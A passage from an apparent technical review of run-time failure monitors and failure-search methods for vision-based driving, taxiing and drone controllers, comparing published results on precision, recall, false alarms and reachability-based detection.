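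How often inspectors reject sound policies matters as much as how often they reject faulty ones. Suppose one policy in ten is faulty, and inspectors reject half of the faulty policies and a fifth of the sound ones. Out of 100 policies, they reject 5 faulty and 18 sound ones, so 78% of their rejections are mistakes. Of the 77 policies they approve, 5 are faulty, so inspection reduces the share of faulty policies from 10% to 6.5%.

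## Whether alarms built on these signals predict failures

Unlike an inspector, a run-time monitor can check every frame of a flight, and researchers can count how often its alarms are right. They usually report recall, the share of failures preceded by an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms followed by a failure. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a monitor that constantly sounds its alarm has a recall of 100%.

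### Predicting steering errors from heat maps

In an early attempt in 2019, Mohseni and colleagues trained a PilotNet-style network to predict steering wheel angle from 54,000 images taken by one front camera, and used VisualBackProp to produce heat maps from the network. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict the first one's steering error from the heat map alone. To give the second network enough errors to learn from, they made its training maps with a weakly trained version of the first.

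They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured how many unsafe cases the second network detected. For comparison, they also trained that network on the camera images.

| Steering angle | Caught from heat maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The heat maps helped a great deal in gentle curves but not at all in the sharpest turns. Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the 42% may reflect a tendency to predict large errors, which would catch more unsafe cases but also raise more false alarms. However, they report that the network trained on heat maps predicted the size of the errors more accurately, which is some evidence that the gain was real.

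The steering network did worst at intersections and in sharp turns, perhaps because it had no navigation data. Neither the camera image nor the heat map shows which way the driver intends to go at an intersection. A monitor can still learn that intersections are risky, but equally well from either kind of picture.

### ThirdEye, step by step

Mohseni and colleagues needed examples of errors for training. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that needs only examples of normal driving and treats unusual heat maps as a warning. They tested it in Udacity's driving simulator on DAVE-2, a steering network designed by Nvidia.

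1. For each camera frame, it computes a SmoothGrad map of the steering angle from 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. It reduces the map to one number. Stocco and colleagues tried the map's average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, and its reconstruction error. For the last of these, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) learns from the maps of normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar maps badly.
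3. It groups the frames into short windows and keeps the highest number in each.
4. Before use, it fits a Gamma distribution, a smooth curve for positive quantities, to the numbers from normal driving in sunshine. The threshold is the value that 95% of this distribution lies below, so about one normal window in twenty should raise a false alarm.
5. In use, it raises an alarm whenever the number for a window exceeds the threshold.

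The second step shows how much a single number can leave out. If h_t(p) is the brightness of pixel p in frame t, and the map has N values, the change since the previous frame is

D_t = (1/N) Σ_p [ h_t(p) − h_(t−1)(p) ]

In this formula as printed, increases and decreases cancel. A bright patch that jumped from the road to the sky would leave the score at zero. The paper describes all its scores as positive, so the program probably used the absolute value of each change.

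The reasoning behind the average-brightness score is also weak. Stocco and colleagues expected heat maps to become dimmer and more scattered when the network drove badly, but their alarm goes off when the brightness is too high. It still caught 89% of failures, so the maps probably became brighter, at least briefly, before most of them. A monitor can be useful even if its inventors are wrong about why it works, but that makes it harder to predict where it will stop working.

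A network without planted faults drove 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness, none of which had appeared in its training. Networks with planted faults, such as wrongly labelled training images or a poor learning rate, drove another 20 laps in sunshine. The car left the road 349 times in all. The score based on changes between frames predicted 98% of these failures three seconds ahead, or about 40 metres of travel at the car's speed of 30 mph.

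The paper's headline result was the 98%, but precision in the same test was 44%, so more than half of the alarms were false. Stocco and colleagues also compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera image itself. Averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, ThirdEye had 99% recall and 44% precision, compared with 86% and 31% for SelfOracle.

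### The 2024 retest

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) retested both monitors on the same set of simulated laps, now with 265 failures. Tonella and Stocco helped develop ThirdEye, so its poor results are unlikely to reflect bias against it.

They also tested ensembles, which need neither heat maps nor autoencoders. An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. All of them process each camera image, and the monitor's score is the variance of their steering angles:

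σ² = (1/n) Σ_k (c_k − c̄)²

where c_k is the command of network k and c̄ is the average of the n commands. Suppose five networks steer by 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees on a sunny road. The average is 2 and the variance is 0.004. In snow, they might steer by −6, 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees. The average is still 2, but the variance is 25.2. Training pushed the networks to agree on sunny roads, whereas nothing made them agree about snow.

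Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that needs less computation, runs a single network many times and switches off a random 5% of its units each time. The table gives averages over the three warning times and all three groups of tests.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | about 260 ms or more |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
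| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |

The table estimates ThirdEye's time by multiplying the fastest ensemble's time by 105, because Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the ensembles. SmoothGrad needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its 20 noisy copies. The researchers ran everything on a CPU, and a GPU would be faster. But in the 260 milliseconds the monitor takes to process one frame, a drone controlled at 50 Hz would receive 13 commands.

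ThirdEye did best on the networks with planted faults, where it caught 95% of failures with a precision of 43%. SelfOracle caught 57% of them. A faulty network can drive off an ordinary sunny road, and a monitor that compares camera images with normal ones has nothing to detect until the car is leaving the road. Stocco and colleagues described a case in which a faulty network missed a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds beforehand, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car was off the road. Heat maps therefore contain information about the network that the camera image lacks. In mild bad weather, however, ThirdEye's precision was 12%.

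### What changed between the two tests

ThirdEye beat SelfOracle in 2022, and the later reversal is partly due to a change in the test protocol. The original studies used 15-frame windows for every recording, but the recordings came from different computers and had different frame rates, so 15 frames did not always cover the same length of time. Grewal and colleagues used each recording's actual frame rate.

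They also tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the results for the best one. ThirdEye did best with the original threshold, which allows false alarms in 5% of normal windows, and SelfOracle with a stricter one that allows 1%. SelfOracle's precision was almost twice as high as in the first test, while ThirdEye's was almost halved. If the ranking of the two monitors depends on such choices, neither test's ranking is reliable.

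The ensembles also had some advantages. Grewal and colleagues built 30 and showed results for three of the best, whereas ThirdEye and SelfOracle were each tested in one configuration. Choosing thresholds and configurations on the test data makes any monitor look better than it would on new data. But the gap between 24% and 96% precision is probably too large to explain this way, and even the ensemble of five networks did far better than ThirdEye.

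It is less clear what the ensembles measured. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for them and scored images from existing recordings, so the ensembles did not include the networks that had driven the car off the road. In the laps with planted faults, the ensemble members' predictions probably differed because the faulty car had drifted into positions that were rare in their training data. That difference is useful as an alarm, but it does not measure uncertainty within the faulty network.

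Agreement between networks is also weak evidence that they are right. In the dashboard lamp example, every network trained on the same recordings could learn to brake only when the lamp was on. They would then all fail to brake for a pedestrian when the lamp was off, and their agreement would give no warning. Ensembles are good at detecting unfamiliar images, but they can miss a spurious cue that was common in the training data.

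### What 24% precision means for an operator

At 24% precision, 76 of every 100 alarms are false. An operator who responds to every alarm will take over unnecessarily about three times for each correct alarm, and one who starts ignoring alarms will miss real failures.

Precision would be much lower in service, because it depends on how often the system fails. The simulated cars left the road between three and four times per lap. Suppose a better car fails once in ten hours. Ten hours contain 36,000 one-second windows, so a threshold that allows false alarms in 5% of them would produce 1,800 false alarms, and precision would be below 0.1% even if the monitor caught the one failure. Many of these alarms would come in clusters, so the operator would notice fewer separate alarms, but still far too many.

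A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. Grewal and colleagues set their ensembles to allow them in one normal window in a thousand. At that rate, the better car would have 36 false alarms in ten hours, and about 3% of alarms would be real. An ensemble with 96% precision in the simulator could therefore have 3% precision in service, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. False alarms per hour of normal operation are therefore a more useful measure for an operator than precision, and testers can count them without waiting for a failure.

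The warning must also come early enough. The 50-network ensemble had a recall of 100% one second before a failure and 84% three seconds before, while ThirdEye had 93% and 82%. A car can brake in three seconds, but a person who has been looking elsewhere needs some of that time to understand what is wrong. A drone can respond by hovering or landing, provided its hovering program does not depend on the failing network.

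### Changes in attributions

A monitor can also look for gradual changes over many images. *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* (Iriarte, Azoubel and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy that directs surveillance boats in a simulated port. The policy takes a simple coloured map of boats, obstacles and targets as input, and outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left or right.

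Their monitor, FADMON, computes approximate Shapley values for every pixel. It keeps the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values for each image and sorts them by size, discarding their positions. It then compares a batch of new images with a reference batch by a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are lists of values from the reference batch, y and y′ are lists from the new batch, and k measures the similarity of two lists. If the batches come from the same distribution, the lists are as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero.

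Iriarte and colleagues created six changed scenarios, three with more obstacles than in training and three with obstacles closely surrounding a boat. FADMON detected the change in all six and raised no alarm for an unchanged scenario. A test on the images themselves detected only two of the six at the 5% significance level, but the same statistic applied to the policy's four output probabilities also detected all six. This second test needed no attributions and took less computation.

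The researchers acknowledge that attributions did not improve detection, but argue that they are useful because an expert can look at them after an alarm. This is a reasonable use, although the expert could instead run the test that needs less computation and compute the heat maps only after it raises an alarm. The researchers also chose the settings of each test to separate these scenarios as clearly as possible, so new ones may be harder to detect. They tested whether the alarms detected changed conditions but did not record whether the boats got into trouble, and a policy may cope well with a few more obstacles.

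### Altered images on a drone

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) tests a simulated drone on adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. When the researchers altered the drone's depth images, it completed the obstacle course in 35% of flights. They compare this with 97% for normal flights, but in those flights an additional program pushed the drone away from obstacles, and the researchers turned it off for the flights with altered images. A fairer comparison is 80%, the share of normal flights the drone completed without that program.

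One detector applied a convolutional network to maps of the Shapley values of all the pixels. It classified 80% of images correctly as normal or altered, but computing the values took 13 to 21 seconds per step of the flight. Another detector used Shapley values for only 48 numbers in a hidden layer and followed them over ten steps. It was right about 90% of the time, and computing the values took 0.019 seconds, less than the 0.056 seconds the drone needed to choose a command.

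The faster detector could run during flight. But normal and altered images were equally common in the test, so the 90% figure overstates how reliable its alarms would be if altered images were rare. If one image in a thousand were altered and the detector were wrong equally often on both kinds, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. It was also trained and tested on the same kind of alteration, and someone trying to mislead a drone could use another.

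Hickling and colleagues do not compare their Shapley-based detector with one that reads the 48 hidden numbers directly, so it is unclear whether the Shapley values helped.

### A probe that predicts crashes

Liang, Lou and colleagues read internal values directly, without computing attributions. In Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the monitor is a probe attached to a frozen driving policy. The three policies in the study represent each road user, the car itself and each piece of the road by separate lists of numbers, called elements. The probe is linear, like those used on robot arms, and gives every element n a risk score ℓ_n. It has one set of weights for road users, one for the car and one for the road. The probe then combines the N scores into one:

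g = log( (1/N) Σ_n exp(ℓ_n) )

The exponential lets one dangerous element raise the overall score sharply. Suppose one pedestrian in a scene scores 6 and the other 99 elements each score −3. The formula gives 1.41, or a risk of 80%, whereas the plain average is −2.91, or a risk of 5%.

Liang and colleagues ran each policy on 220 simulated routes and recorded its collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They trained the probe on 132 of the routes to recognise frames from the two seconds before such a failure, used 44 to choose settings, and tested it on the other 44. The probe has at most 2,300 weights and adds no more than 2.7% to the policy's running time.

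One study compared a probe that reads a policy's internal values with three monitors that don't use them. For a policy called DriveTransformer, the best of the three monitors measures how much the car's recent plans and commands have been changing. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random frame from just before a failure scores higher than a random other frame, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The probe scored 0.833 and the simpler monitor scored 0.715.

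For an alarm, however, the researchers had to choose a threshold. They allowed false alarms in 5% of frames, which gave these results:

| Driving policy | Failures caught by the probe | Failures caught by the plan-change monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 57.3% |
| VAD | 71.3% | 72.3% |

With DriveTransformer, the probe and the simpler monitor each missed about half of the failures. The probe's ROC-AUC was higher partly because it flagged more of the frames before each failure (30.0% against 14.5%), which doesn't help much if the first alarm comes at about the same time. Counting missed failures as zero, the probe gave an average warning of 0.70 seconds, against 0.63 for the simpler monitor. For the failures it caught, the probe's average was about 1.4 seconds. The test counted at most one failure per route, so the difference between 49.7% and 50.5%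 is less than one failure. Even the clear advantage with UniAD is at most seven failures.

False alarms in 5% of frames add up to three minutes in every hour of trouble-free driving. A monitor that did no better than chance in this test had an average precision of 8%, which suggests that about 8% of the frames came shortly before a failure. If so, about a third of the frames the probe flags would be real warnings. The probe's precision would be lower on a car that failed less often.

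With thresholds fixed in advance, the probe caught 69 to 72% of failures on 220 new routes, with false alarms in 2.7 to 6.4% of frames. On 20 routes from a different benchmark, it caught 50 to 68%. All of these routes were simulated. Liang and colleagues say that real driving would need separate validation and that their results are not a safety certificate.

Most of the information came from the part of the policy that represents the car's own motion and plan. A probe with access to this part alone caught 49.5% of DriveTransformer's failures, almost as many as the full probe. Much of that information may also be available outside the policy, from the car's speed and planned path. The plan-change monitor used only a simple summary of such data and, unlike the probe, did not learn from recorded failures. To find out what internal access adds, researchers would have to train an equally good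 monitor on speed and planned path alone. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether internal values improve predictions for a monitor that already has the car's state and plan.

### Failure detectors for robot arms

Robot researchers also disagree about whether a monitor needs access to the policy's internal values. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses these values and studies whether training on deliberately altered scenes keeps the monitor reliable when conditions change. *RAFAIL* (2026) does not use them, partly because they may not be easily available in every design, and instead tracks the relationships between objects that matter for the task, such as a gripper and a cup. *Foresight* (2026) uses a separate world model to predict how a scene will develop under the robot's actions, and learns only from whether each recorded run succeeded.

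*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests FIPER, a monitor that scores how unusual a robot's observations are and how uncertain its actions are, and raises an alarm only when both scores are high. If each score were too high in 5% of normal cases and the two were independent, both would be too high in 0.25% of cases, and at least one would be in 9.75%. In the experiments, requiring both scores to be high still caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than raising an alarm when either was high. The paper recommends the either-score rule, which is more sensitive, for robots that could injure someone or break something expensive.

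*SAFECAST*, *Foresight* and FIPER set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming a particular curve such as ThirdEye's Gamma distribution. In its simplest form, the engineer records the highest score from each of n successful runs and sorts these scores. To allow false alarms in a share α of successful runs, the threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

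where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This limit applies to a whole run, which is much better for an operator than 5% of one-second windows.

The guarantee holds only if the new run has the same conditions as the recorded runs, which *Foresight* names as a limitation of its thresholds. If the lighting changes, every run may exceed the threshold, including the successful ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so a monitor whose scores are random numbers can satisfy it.

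*Foresight* may also be unsuitable for fast movements because its world model takes so much computation. A robot arm can often pause while a program checks its next movement, but a drone in forward flight can't. Like *Foresight*, *ReAP* (2026) makes its prediction depend on the action. It estimates the risk of what the robot is about to do instead of recognising a failure from the image.

### Using a monitor before release

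Before release, a monitor could help engineers decide which simulated runs to look at. The policy would fly thousands of courses, and engineers would start by watching the flights with the highest peak risk scores. False alarms are much less of a problem here, because each one takes only a few minutes of an engineer's time and doesn't interrupt a flight.

Suppose 1,000 flights end well, but the policy only just avoided a mistake in 20 of them. A monitor that flags half of these 20 and 5% of the others will flag 59 flights, including 10 with a near-mistake. An engineer who chose 59 flights at random would expect to find about one. A precision of 17% would be unacceptable for an alarm during flight, but it saves a lot of work for an engineer reviewing flights afterwards.

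The simulator already records every crash, so nobody needs a heat map or a probe to find the flights that ended in a tree. It also tracks the exact position of everything, so it can list the flights that passed within 20 centimetres of a branch, or in which the drone would have hit something half a second later without a correction. A monitor is useful only if it also finds weak flights that look safe by these measures. For instance, a drone might pass a tree at a comfortable distance when a small change in the light would have sent it the other way.

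Researchers could test this by taking the 50 successful flights with the highest risk scores and the 50 that came closest to an obstacle, repeating each flight many times with slightly different light, wind and starting position, and counting the crashes. If the flights with high risk scores crashed more often than the close flights, or for different reasons, the monitor would be worth using. The tests of ThirdEye, the ensembles and the driving probe can't answer this because they scored each monitor on how well it predicted failures that the simulator recorded anyway.

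A monitor is more useful on real test flights than in simulation, because there is no simulator to provide the distance to every branch and a safety pilot often takes over before a failure occurs. It could search hours of recordings for moments worth reviewing. But with a threshold set on simulated images, the alarm may go off constantly on real ones, so engineers would first have to recalibrate the threshold using real flights that went well.

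## Searching for failures first and explaining them afterwards

A monitor can only rank flights that somebody has already flown or simulated. If a few numbers can describe a machine's situation, a program can instead check almost every situation and mark those that lead to failure, leaving people to explain why. The best-documented example is TaxiNet, a convolutional network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on its right wing. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched for its failures in the flight simulator X-Plane.

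Their aircraft is a Cessna 208B rolling along a runway at Grant County International Airport at 5 m/s. Its state consists of three numbers: its sideways distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the sideways distance p̂ in metres and the heading error θ̂ in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the turn rate:

u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

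The network and the rule together form the policy. It fails if the aircraft gets 10 metres or more from the centreline, which puts the aircraft off the runway.

### Working backwards from the runway edge

The backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within a time limit T. To compute it, the program gives every state x a margin l(x) = 10 − |p|, where p is the true sideways distance. The value V of a state is the smallest margin the aircraft will have on the path that starts there:

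V(x) = min l(x(τ)) over all times τ from 0 to T

The tube contains every state with V ≤ 0. The program doesn't have to follow each path to its end, because the value of a state depends only on its own margin and the value of the next state:

V(x) = min( l(x), V(next(x)) )

Suppose an aircraft can only move sideways, and at each step it moves back towards the centreline by half the distance that the network estimates. Positive numbers are to the right of the centreline. A runway marking makes the network's estimate wrong at 4 and 7 metres, and the estimate is also wrong at −4 metres.

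| True position | Network's estimate | Next position | Margin now | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (off the runway) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −6 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −4 | −8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The aircraft at 8 metres is in the tube even though the network's estimate there is perfect. The correct command takes it to 4 metres, where the marking causes an error in the network's estimate. At −4 metres the estimate is wrong by 4 metres, but the aircraft ends up on the centreline. A list of failures based only on where the network's estimate is wrong would therefore omit 8 metres and wrongly include −4 metres. With perfect estimates everywhere, an aircraft starting at 4, 7 or 8 metres would return to the centre, so the network's errors cause those three failures.

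For TaxiNet, Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states, about a million in all. Neighbouring states are 22 cm apart sideways, 1.5 metres apart along the runway and about half a degree apart in heading. The simulator renders one image for each state, TaxiNet processes it, and the rule gives the turn rate. The rest of the calculation needs no more images. A real path rarely passes exactly through grid points, so the program treats V as a function of state and time, and solves

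min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u), l(x) − V } = 0

where f(x, u) is the aircraft's motion under the command u. The first term keeps V constant along the aircraft's path, and the second stops V from exceeding the current margin.

The search took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every state would have taken 67.5 days, because each run takes 6 seconds and renders new images throughout. The search result is an approximation, and it can miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow gap between grid points.

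### The marking at 110 metres

Some starting states lead to failure with any network, such as one close to the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed a second tube for an ideal controller, which uses the same steering rule but always receives the true position and heading. The ideal tube lies inside the real one, and the network causes the failures that start from states in the real tube but outside the ideal one.

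Many of these states were near the runway's edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and faces away from the centreline, the camera captures only a small part of the runway, and TaxiNet's estimates are poor. The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left. The camera sits on the right wing, so it has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

The tube also changed along the runway. At 110 metres it had an unusually large bulge for aircraft that started on the right with a negative heading. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one state in the bulge and looked at the camera images. A side marking was in view, and the aircraft steered towards it as if it were the centreline, then left the runway. When they covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch and repeated the run, the aircraft taxied successfully.

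The tube for 9 p.m. had no such bulge there. The marking was too dark to see, and an aircraft starting from the same state stayed on the runway. To check this explanation, the researchers blended the morning image's marking into the night image at several strengths and changed nothing else. TaxiNet's position error fell as the marking got darker. At 190 metres, however, the night tube was larger near the left edge because darkness made the centreline hard to see.

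### Who found what

The search identified the starting states that lead off the runway, and the comparison with the ideal controller separated out the failures the network was responsible for. Neither calculation included information about markings. A person noticed the odd bulge in a plot of the tube, chose one run, looked at ordinary camera frames and guessed the cause. The patch, an object-removal test, and the blended images then confirmed the guess. Chakraborty and Bansal drew no attribution heat maps, and they describe the analysis of the failures as mainly manual.

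Inspection worked well here because the search had left the inspectors only a short series of images to explain. They knew that the run would fail, roughly where, and that a perfect position estimate would have prevented the failure. An engineer looking through a million images of a runway would have little reason to stop at a side marking.

The tube may not have been needed to find this failure. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to produce one example, which is less than 15 minutes at 6 seconds a run, although Chakraborty and Bansal present the figure as evidence that random search struggles. Recognising the example would be harder. In a later test on the same runway, about a quarter of all starting states led to failure, so 145 random runs might include nearly 40 failures, most of them with more ordinary causes. The tube makes an unusual group easier to notice because it shows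 all the failures in one plot. It also shows which regions are safe.

The same method worked on a wheeled robot that navigates offices with a colour camera. Five numbers describe the robot's state, and the researchers computed the states from which it reaches its goal without a collision. In one hallway, the robot turned into a wall. When they recoloured that wall to match another wall, the network directed the robot along the floor instead. The robot also drove into a glass door and tried to squeeze through gaps that were too narrow. More training images might help with the wall failure, while Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding depth information to help with the narrow gaps.

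### Detectors trained on the failures

The tube also provides labels, so nobody has to label images by hand. An image belongs to a failure if it was rendered from a state inside the tube and is safe otherwise. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, computed tubes for three runways at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., each under clear and overcast skies. They trained an image classifier on 240,000 labelled images and tested it at 5 p.m. on the same runways and on two new ones.

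In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) repeated the experiment with labels from a different calculation. They trained a neural network to approximate V, with the time of day and cloud cover as extra inputs, so one network covered all the conditions on a runway. They also set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, this time to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. To catch 99.5% of failures, the detector had to raise an alarm whenever it gave an image more than about a 2% chance of belonging to a failure.

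The table gives results for overcast skies in the late afternoon or evening. Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classified correctly.

| Runway | Used in training | 2023 recall | 2023 accuracy | 2024 recall | 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 92.2% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 95.9% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Eielson | Yes | 93.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
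| Newark | No | 94.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 91.1% |
| San Francisco | No | 90.6% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 70.1% |

These recall figures are high for places and lighting that were not in the detectors' training data. But the 2024 detector missed its 99.5% target in five of the ten combinations of runway and sky. Conformal prediction's guarantee did not apply here, because none of the images used to set the threshold showed evening light or the two new runways.

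At San Francisco, the 2024 detector caught nearly every failure but misclassified about 30% of all images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms on safe views. Adding test images to the threshold calculation reduced its accuracy further, to 64.8%. The test images came from states spread across the whole runway, so an aircraft that stays near the centreline might trigger fewer false alarms. Even so, a pilot would probably not tolerate this detector at San Francisco.

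Both detectors had trouble near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. They also handled yellow lines on a test runway poorly. These lines caused TaxiNet to make errors, but none of the training runways had them. A detector of this kind learns from the failures the search has found, so a new kind of misleading marking can cause TaxiNet to fail without triggering the detector.

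Gupta and colleagues also compared the tube's labels with labels based on large errors in TaxiNet's estimates and labels based on disagreement within an ensemble of five networks. Both alternatives marked some harmless states as failures and missed some dangerous ones, as in the one-dimensional example. The researchers plotted the comparison for a few thresholds but gave no recall figures for the alternatives, so it is hard to say how much worse the alternatives were.

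### Slowing down after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can respond to it. Gupta and colleagues slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each image the detector flagged and returned it to TaxiNet's normal control at the next safe image. In one test on the Grant County runway, this cut the share of starting states that led to failure from 25.75% to 18.24%. With the 2024 detector, Chakraborty and colleagues cut it to 14.83%.

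Part of this improvement may come from the time limit. The 2023 tubes cover 8 seconds and the 2024 tubes cover 10. The system processes 25 images a second, so even if the detector flags every image, the aircraft loses only 0.25 m/s each second and needs 20 seconds to stop. An aircraft could therefore count as safe even though it is still rolling towards the edge when the calculation ends. Running the calculation for longer would show how many of these aircraft stop on the runway.

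Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that steers by a noisy satellite position whenever the detector raises an alarm. This greatly reduced the number of failures, although an aircraft with access to that position could use it all the time.

Retraining TaxiNet on images from the failures shrank the tube by 20%, but in some states the new network did worse than the old one. On the Atlanta runway, it still failed where another runway joined from the right, a layout the added images did not include. An engineer would have to run the search again after each round of retraining, because fixing known failures can create new ones.

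### Few dimensions and a rendered world

A grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The wheeled robot's five variables required 24 million grid states and about 6.5 days of computing. A standard quadrotor model has twelve variables, which describe position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. Even ten grid values for each would produce a trillion states. The program could reuse images, since the view depends only on position and orientation, but it would still have to compute a value for every state.

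Learned approximations, such as the one Chakraborty and colleagues used, scale better than grids. Theirs took about 15 hours for three state variables and two environmental ones, while a grid would have taken an estimated 19. But a neural network that approximates the tube can be wrong about a small region, which is where an unusual failure is likely to be.

The calculation also assumes that the current state determines the command. This is true of TaxiNet, which processes one image at a time, but not of policies with memory. The Crazyflie policy receives four frames and its previous command, so two drones with the same position and velocity may receive different commands. A complete state would have to include those earlier inputs or, for a recurrent policy, the whole internal memory.

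The results also depend on what the simulator draws. If X-Plane had left out the side marking, the tube would have had no bulge at 110 metres, and that place would have looked safe on the plot. TaxiNet was trained on X-Plane images, and none of these experiments used a real aircraft. The experiments found real failures of the network on rendered images, but it could fail elsewhere on a real runway with dirt, glare and worn paint.

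### Replacing the camera with an equation

A tube computed from sampled images can miss failures between the samples. Proving that a whole range of states is safe requires a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce in those states. Researchers therefore train a small network to generate the camera image from the state, and analyse that network together with the policy.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, searched for failures first in a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. Their image generator takes as input the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. They divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In each cell, they first simulated many random starts. If none failed, they tried to prove that no start in the cell could fail under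 any of the conditions.

With a grey-scale image generator from earlier work, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 3,868 cells undecided. With their own colour image generator, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. Some of the failures are unavoidable, since no policy can stop a car that starts too fast and too close.

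Random sampling found most of the failing runs, while the proofs took up most of the 1,043 hours of GPU time for the grey-scale system. An engineer who mainly wants examples of failures to inspect may therefore not need the proofs. They matter when someone has to justify the claim that a region contains no failures.

The proofs apply to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained it on simulated frames. This is a serious limitation for failures like the one at 110 metres. In their version of the taxiing task, the state contains only sideways position and heading, and distance along the runway is one of several sources of variation between images. A generator could reproduce a typical runway accurately and still leave out one side marking.

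A heat map can help decide which details the generator must get right. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, make such a map by covering patches of the image, and they train the generator with a heavier penalty for errors in influential pixels. A second penalty compares the policy's command for the generated image with its command for the real one. This is a sensible precaution because comparing commands can reveal errors in details that the policy uses but the heat map misses.

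### Searches on drones

Some failures take little searching to find. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy trained by behavioural cloning matched its expert almost perfectly on recorded frames, with a median error of 0.02 m/s in the first velocity it planned, but it failed all 60 simulated missions. To find out why, the experimenters replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. They found that the policy was mostly repeating its previous command. Replacing that command changed the policy's output by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or goal changed it by 0.01 m/s.

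When the experimenters withheld the previous command, the policy came to rely on the measured velocity instead. A correct explanation of one failure therefore may not lead directly to a fix.

In *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting*, Miao, Yuceel and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which a program can move, add or delete racing gates in a photorealistic copy of a real room. When they deleted all the gates, an earlier policy kept flying its memorised route, which suggests it steered by the background. For their own policy, they divided the possible gate positions into regions, measured crashes and the drone's distance from the gate's centre in each, and drew more training tracks from the regions with the worst scores.

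In simulation, their quadrotor passed every gate with or without this targeted training. On the real drone, the targeted version passed 59 of 60 gates on the two tracks with fixed gates, and the version trained on random tracks passed 57. That difference is too small to show that targeting helped in real flight. In the real flights, the network that finds gates also sometimes mistook a ladder in the background for a gate, a problem absent from the simulated results. As with the runway marking, the cause was easy to understand once someone could examine a failed flight.

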